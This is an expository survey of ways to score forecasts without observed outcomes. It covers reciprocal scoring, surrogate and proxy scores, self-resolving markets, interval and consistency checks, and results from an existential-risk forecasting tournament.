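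Someone who wants to prevent disasters should not grade a successful warning as a mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock remark that it would be wrong to celebrate predicting an "avertable trainwreck". A forecaster who makes her warning conditional on nobody acting avoids a penalty when somebody does, but her record then contains only the warnings that people ignored.

Those warnings can give a misleading picture of her skill. Suppose she is perfectly calibrated and issues 100 warnings, each giving a different product a 50% chance of injuring someone if the company sells it unchanged. The company, which has its own engineers, changes 40 of the 50 products that would have injured someone and 10 of the 50 that would not. Of the 50 products it sells unchanged, ten injure someone. Her 50% warnings seem to come true only 20% of the time, and she looks like an alarmist because the company acted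 on most of her warnings about products that would have caused injuries. To measure her calibration without this bias, the company would have to pick some of her warnings at random and sell those products unchanged, even if its engineers also thought them dangerous.

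## Scoring without an outcome

An organiser who will never see an outcome can still compare a forecast with other people's forecasts, the forecaster's answers to related questions, or her record on resolved questions. Each comparison rewards something slightly different from accuracy.

### Reciprocal scoring

The simplest substitute for an outcome is to pay people for agreeing. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces this idea to a 2004 computer game in which two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does best to write "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Paying for agreement therefore discourages people from using what only they know.

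Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues propose for questions about policies, is meant to weaken this effect. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two separate groups, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to be well informed and unbiased, her best guess of its median is also her best guess of the truth.

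In their model, a forecaster cares about the truth as well as the prize. Let T be her estimate of the outcome and G the average she expects from the others. If c and m are the weights she gives to truth and prize, and both losses are squared distances, her best report is

(cT + mG) / (c + m).

This equals T whenever G equals T. But if she expects 400,000 deaths in an epidemic, thinks the others will say 280,000, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best report is 310,000.

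Forecasters rewarded for agreeing can also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all build careful models and reach 500 million. If they win the prize only when all three match, none of them gains by switching answers alone. The lazy answers are no longer stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and expects careful work to lead to the same number.

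Private information is harder to protect. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that none of them finds it is 0.5%. But about five would find it, which is too few to move the median unless they persuade their colleagues. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large groups that discuss the questions internally. They also recommend anonymity between groups, since two friends in different groups could agree on their numbers.

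### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions with known answers. In June 2021 they asked online participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, COVID-19 deaths in India and the temperature in New York, and to give five quantiles for each. The researchers had randomly assigned the 1,284 people who remained after exclusions to three groups. One group expected a Brier score based on the real outcomes, and another expected a score based on the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In each of these two groups, the five best forecasters would win $100 each. The control group was entered in a lottery with the same prizes. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

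The main measure was the squared error of each person's median forecast, standardised so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better.

| Condition | People | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring beat the control condition (p = 0.001) and did not differ detectably from the Brier score (p = 0.40). But the standard errors were about 0.05 per group, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 between the two, which is half the Brier score's advantage over the control condition.

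Lehmann points out that this differed slightly from the proposed method, in which two groups predict each other, because the participants predicted a separate panel of superforecasters. The participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. The superforecasters also had real outcomes to predict, which a panel on an unanswerable question would not have.

The study provides little evidence about intervals, although the researchers collected them. Its second measure added up the squared distances between the outcome and all five quantiles, which is not a proper score. In the researchers' example, someone gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as her quantiles and the temperature turns out to be 75. Her penalty is 1,125, but it would have been 125 if she had answered 80 for all five. On this measure the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51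 against −0.61, p = 0.03). The reciprocal group's typical range between the lowest and highest quantiles was wider on eight of the ten questions and equal on the other two, so its worse score may only reflect its wider ranges.

The second study used the method on questions that nobody could resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks predicting American COVID-19 deaths, first assuming no sudden change of policy and then assuming each of 13 hypothetical policies. The organisers paid them according to the squared distance between their quantiles and the other team's medians.

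The two teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlations were lower for the 25% and 75% quantiles, at 0.60 and 0.74. Both teams favoured a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters as a whole expected to save over 40,000 lives. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning only large gatherings, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones.

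Agreement between the teams shows that the method can produce stable answers, but the teams read the same news and the same epidemiological models. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Seven agreed they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even where it might be inaccurate.

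### Correcting a noisy stand-in

Surrogate scoring rules are meant to recover the score a forecaster would have received from the real outcome. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) starts with a yes-or-no event y and a stand-in z that is sometimes wrong. The error rates are e₀, the chance that z is 1 when y is 0, and e₁, the chance that z is 0 when y is 1.

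If the organiser treats z as the truth, she distorts the forecasts. Suppose e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, and a forecaster gives an event a probability of 1%. The chance that z is 1 is 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.6%, so the forecaster does best to report 10.6%. This is far above 1% because most of the stand-in's positives are false when events are rare.

The correction combines the scores for both possible outcomes. If S(p, y) is a proper score for a forecast p, the surrogate score is

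[(1 − e₀)S(p, 1) − e₁S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when z = 1,

[(1 − e₁)S(p, 0) − e₀S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when z = 0.

A forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. With the same error rates, the surrogate score is −0.26 when z is 1 and 0.74 when z is 0. If the event happened, z is 1 with probability 0.7, and the average surrogate score is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04. If it didn't, the average is 0.1 × (−0.26) + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.64. In both cases the expected surrogate score equals the Brier score for the true outcome. The method fails only when e₀ + e₁ = 1, because z then carries no information about y. Near that point the denominator is close to zero and individual scores become very noisy.

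Organisers rarely know the error rates, so they have to estimate them from the forecasters' answers. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) describes a version in which z is drawn at random, and its probability of being 1 is the average of the other people's forecasts. The organiser then estimates the error rates from patterns of agreement across many questions.

A simple case shows why agreement contains this information. Suppose three people answer many similar yes-or-no questions, with identical error rates and independent mistakes. The organiser can count how often one given person says yes, how often two given people both do, and how often all three do. With the error rates above and events that happen 20% of the time, these shares are 22%, 10.6% and 6.9%. That gives her three equations for three unknowns, e₀, e₁ and how often the events happen. However,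 the shares would be the same if the events happened 80% of the time and people usually gave the wrong answer. Liu and Chen therefore also require one outside fact, such as whether yes or no is more often the correct answer.

Estimating accuracy from agreement depends mainly on two assumptions. The questions must be similar enough that error rates from one apply to another, and people's errors must be independent given the true answer. If everyone relies on the same mistaken report, they will agree with each other, and the organiser will wrongly conclude that they are accurate.

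For rare events, even a small mistake in the estimated error rates matters. If the organiser in the earlier example believes that e₀ is 9% when it is 10%, a forecaster who believes the chance is 1% does best to report 2.6%. An organiser could learn the error rates from everyday questions, but questions about unprecedented disasters aren't much like those.

The method has done fairly well on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues took 14 sets of human forecasts and used surrogate scores and four similar methods to rank the forecasters without using the outcomes. On each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top 10%, or of the top ten people if that was more. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the people selected by surrogate scores averaged 0.225, against 0.290 for a plain average of everyone. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes the same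 kind of score for predictions of whether published research findings can be reproduced.

The averages hide some failures. On one set of 50 questions, which the majority answered correctly 76% of the time, selection by surrogate score cut the error from 0.347 to 0.116. On another set of 90 questions, where the majority was right 62% of the time, it raised the error from 0.473 to 0.522, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Selection helped on a third set where the majority was right only 58% of the time, so a weak majority did not always lead to failure. Without outcomes, an organiser could not have known whether selection had raised or lowered the error.

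A related method, proxy scoring, omits the correction and scores each forecast directly against a number such as the average of other people's forecasts. If that proxy x has the right expected value q, then

E[(p − x)²] = (p − q)² + Var(x),

and the forecaster still does best to report q. Lehmann cites research by Atanasov and colleagues on unlikely events, in which proxy scoring improved accuracy over no incentive and did about as well as the Brier score. But the argument needs a proxy that is right on average, and an organiser without outcomes can't check that it is.

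### Self-resolving markets

Another design has later forecasters settle the scores of earlier ones. In the market that Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose, people arrive one at a time, see all previous forecasts and state their own probability of a yes-or-no event. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final forecast r then takes the place of the outcome. Someone who moved the market's probability from q₀ to q receives

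r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

where higher is better. If she raised it from 30% to 50% and the last forecaster says 60%, she gains 0.17. If the last forecaster says 20%, she loses 0.17.

The last forecaster makes a reasonable judge because she has seen everyone else's forecasts, but this also tempts early forecasters to try to influence her. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last k people a flat fee, so that everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast is at least k steps away from it. They prove that an individual's influence shrinks exponentially as k grows.

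The required k depends on how much each person knows. Suppose everyone has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. By their formula, 45 later forecasters are enough to keep a person's expected influence on the final probability below one percentage point. If the clues are right 60% of the time, the number rises to 149. These are upper bounds, so smaller markets may work, but few panels on specialised risks have 149 independently informed members.

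Honest reporting is an equilibrium under five assumptions:

- Everyone is fully rational and indifferent to risk, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone starts from the same prior beliefs about the event and the clues.
- Different clues lead to different beliefs, so that others can work out a person's clue from her forecast.
- The clues are independent of one another once the outcome is given.
- No clue is close to worthless, and none is close to conclusive.

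When honesty is an equilibrium, no forecaster gains by being the only one to lie, but a forecaster who expects others to lie may do better by lying too. In one dishonest equilibrium, everyone repeats the same number. Participants have little reason to choose it, because nobody improves on the previous forecast and so nobody is paid. The assumption of a shared prior seems more worrying for forecasts of catastrophe. If everyone starts from the same mistaken belief about how dangerous a technology is, and the clues are weak, the last forecaster inherits the mistake and the others are paid for having shared it.

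Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their market on people when they published it, and they call such tests the most important next step. Lehmann reviewed over 25 mechanisms of this general kind, found the evidence for them sparse and weak, and does not yet recommend using them. Many are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay. He also notes that a proper score still encourages honest answers if the organiser checks only a few of them, chosen at random. An organiser who can check even a few answers should probably use a proper score instead.

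### Why intervals shrink

A stand-in for the missing outcome must have the right spread as well as the right average to score an interval forecast, whereas the right average is enough for a probability. The median of a group's forecasts has far too little spread to score intervals.

Suppose an organiser asks for 90% intervals and calculates the Winkler score using the median M of another group's best guesses in place of the outcome. The proof that forecasters do best by reporting their honest quantiles still holds, but for M instead of the real outcome. A forecaster's best interval therefore runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile of her distribution for M, however uncertain she is about the real outcome.

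If a forecaster's interval is scored against the group's median, her best report can be much narrower than her honest interval for the outcome. For example, if her distributions for the outcome and the median are normal with the same mean, but with standard deviations of 10 and 1, her honest 90% interval is the mean ± 16.4, while her best report is the mean ± 1.6.

| Interval | Expected score against the group's median | Expected score against the outcome |
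|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 16.4 | 32.9 | 41.3 |
| Mean ± 1.6 | 4.1 | 132 |

The narrow interval has about a 13% chance of containing the outcome. Improving the panel by adding people makes the problem worse. If individual guesses vary around a common value with a standard deviation of 4, the median of 25 independent guesses has a standard deviation of about 1. With 100 guesses, it falls to 0.5, and the best interval narrows to ± 0.8.

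The fix is to ask the other group for intervals too, and to score each end of the forecaster's interval by its distance from the group's median for that end. If she expects the group to report ± 16.4, she reports ± 16.4 too. Karger and colleagues did this in their second study.

An organiser who has the group's full distribution can also draw outcomes from it and compute the interval's average Winkler score over them. In the example, the group's distribution has a standard deviation of 10, and the forecaster's uncertainty about its centre has a standard deviation of 1. From her point of view, the simulated outcomes therefore have a standard deviation of √101, about 10.05, and her best interval is ± 16.5, almost the same as her honest one.

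Neither repair can test whether the group's endpoints are in the right place. If a forecaster knows that the other group always gives intervals half as wide as they should be, she scores best by copying those intervals. The same would happen if an organiser used language models as the panel, since their intervals are usually too narrow.

The COVID-19 study contains a real example of this. The forecasters' median 5% and 95% quantiles for American deaths in 2021 were 28,410 and 300,000, but the official count had already reached almost 317,000 by 29 September. A forecaster who gave exactly those endpoints would have had a nearly perfect reciprocal score, but with an outcome of 317,000 her Winkler score would have been 271,590 + 20 × 17,000, or about 612,000. With the same outcome, a colleague who gave 50,000 to 450,000 would have had a lower, and therefore better, Winkler score of 400,000,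 but a poor reciprocal score, because her upper endpoint was 150,000 above the group's median. The group's interval for the 2020 total, about 210,000 to 450,000, did contain the outcome of 379,000.

Surrogate scores can in principle be extended to intervals, because the Winkler score is a sum over yes-or-no events:

IS = (b − a) + (2/α) ∫ 1{y ≤ x} dx + (2/α) ∫ 1{y > x} dx,

where the first integral runs over all x below a and the second over all x above b. The organiser could replace each indicator with a corrected stand-in for the event "the outcome is above x" or "the outcome is at most x". She would then need error rates for every threshold, including those beyond the ends of the interval. Only about one outcome in twenty lies above an honest upper end, so 100 questions would contain about five examples from which to learn how often people miss such an event.

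Dividing the range into bins runs into the same shortage. A yes-or-no question has two error rates, but a question with ten bins has 90, one for each way of mistaking one bin for another. Wang and colleagues therefore expect versions with several outcomes to be less reliable. They suggest identifying good forecasters on yes-or-no questions, then giving their other forecasts more weight. Srinivasan and colleagues would also divide a continuous quantity into separate yes-or-no markets, but they warn that this may measure fat tails badly, which could be catastrophic for anyone who relies on the result.

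### Consistency checks

A grader can also check one person's forecasts for contradictions, which requires neither outcomes nor other forecasters. The easiest check is whether the intervals nest, meaning that the 50% central interval lies inside the 90% one. Some people fail this check. In their first study, Karger and colleagues excluded 72 of 1,479 participants, partly because their quantiles were out of order on at least two questions.

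Forecasts for different periods must also be consistent with each other. If a forecaster puts the chance of a nuclear war at 1% in each decade, given none before, she must put the chance of one within seven decades at 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%. Someone who says 1% for the next decade and 1% for all seven contradicts herself unless she thinks the later decades carry no risk.

Expected counts can be added across periods, but the ends of intervals generally can't. Suppose a forecaster's 90% interval is 335 to 465 incidents for each of two years, and her distributions for the two years are normal and independent. Her 90% interval for the total should be about 707 to 893, which is narrower than the 670 to 930 obtained by adding the ends. If the same unknown trend drives both years, 670 to 930 may be right. A grader who doesn't know how the years are related can still use a weaker rule. The total can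 exceed 930 only if at least one year exceeds 465. Each year has a 5% chance of that, so the chance that the total exceeds 930 is at most 10%, and the forecaster's 90% quantile for the total can't be above 930.

A third check looks at revisions. If a forecaster expects to raise her probability next month, she should raise it now, so her changes should average zero whatever she knew beforehand. They should also be the right size. Let p₀ be her first probability and p_T her latest. If her revisions are unpredictable, then on average over many questions

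Σ (change in p)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T).

The left side measures how much her forecast moved, and the right side measures how much her uncertainty fell. Suppose that on 50 unrelated questions she starts at 20%, goes up to 30% and comes back to 20%. Her movement is 0.02 per question, but she is no more certain than when she started, which suggests she overreacts to news. The grader can compute both sides before any question resolves.

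This rule applies to probabilities of fixed events, such as "more than 500 incidents", but not to the ends of an interval, because an honest forecaster's intervals should narrow as information arrives. A forecaster with a standard deviation of 10 who expects to learn facts that account for 64% of the variance can predict that her 90% interval will shrink from ± 16.4 to ± 9.9.

A forecaster can pass all these checks and still be badly wrong. Suppose she is certain that serious accidents at a chemical plant follow a Poisson distribution with a rate of one in 1,000 years, when the true rate is one in ten years. Her expected counts for one, ten and 100 years are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which are consistent with each other. Her 90% intervals are [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0, 1], and they nest correctly with those at other levels. She never revises her rate, so she trivially passes the check that revisions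 be unpredictable. But the true rate implies about ten accidents in 100 years, and if exactly ten happen, her 100-year interval scores 1 + 20 × 9 = 181.

A rival gives a 10% chance of an accident in each of the next two years and a 15% chance of at least one accident over the two years. If he considers the years independent, he fails the consistency check, because the last figure should be 19%. All his numbers are still far closer to the truth than hers. Contradictions are good evidence of carelessness, but a grader who ranked forecasters by consistency would put her above him. Forecasters can also remove contradictions with a spreadsheet, without learning anything about accidents.

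### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

The remaining substitute is a forecaster's record on questions that have resolved. The largest attempt to use such records for catastrophic risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks up to 2100 and many shorter-term developments. For the distant questions, the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts.

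The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Months of discussion, with incentives to persuade the other side, did little to bring the groups' forecasts closer together.

In 2025 the institute compared the shorter-term forecasts with what happened. Overall, it could not distinguish the superforecasters' accuracy from the experts'. Both groups had expected too much progress in some climate technologies and too little in AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

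| AI result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four questions are clearly not independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all four results. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If one common cause decided all four, the evidence would be closer to that of a single question, where the ratios run from 2.2 to 3.7.

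Even strong evidence about AI progress would settle only part of the disagreement about extinction. The probability of extinction by AI is the chance that AI becomes capable enough to cause it, multiplied by the chance that it then does. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by multiplying 50% by 0.76%. If the recent results persuaded her that such AI is certain to arrive, her estimate would rise to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap concerns what very capable AI would do and whether people could control it, which benchmark scores don't measure.

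The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so giving more weight to the most accurate people would not have favoured either side. A relationship would have been hard to interpret, because nobody can estimate the correlation between near-term skill and skill at forecasting extinction without a record of long-run outcomes. If that correlation were 0.2, a forecaster two standard deviations above average on near-term questions would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average on long-run ones. If it were 0.8, the figure would be 1.6.
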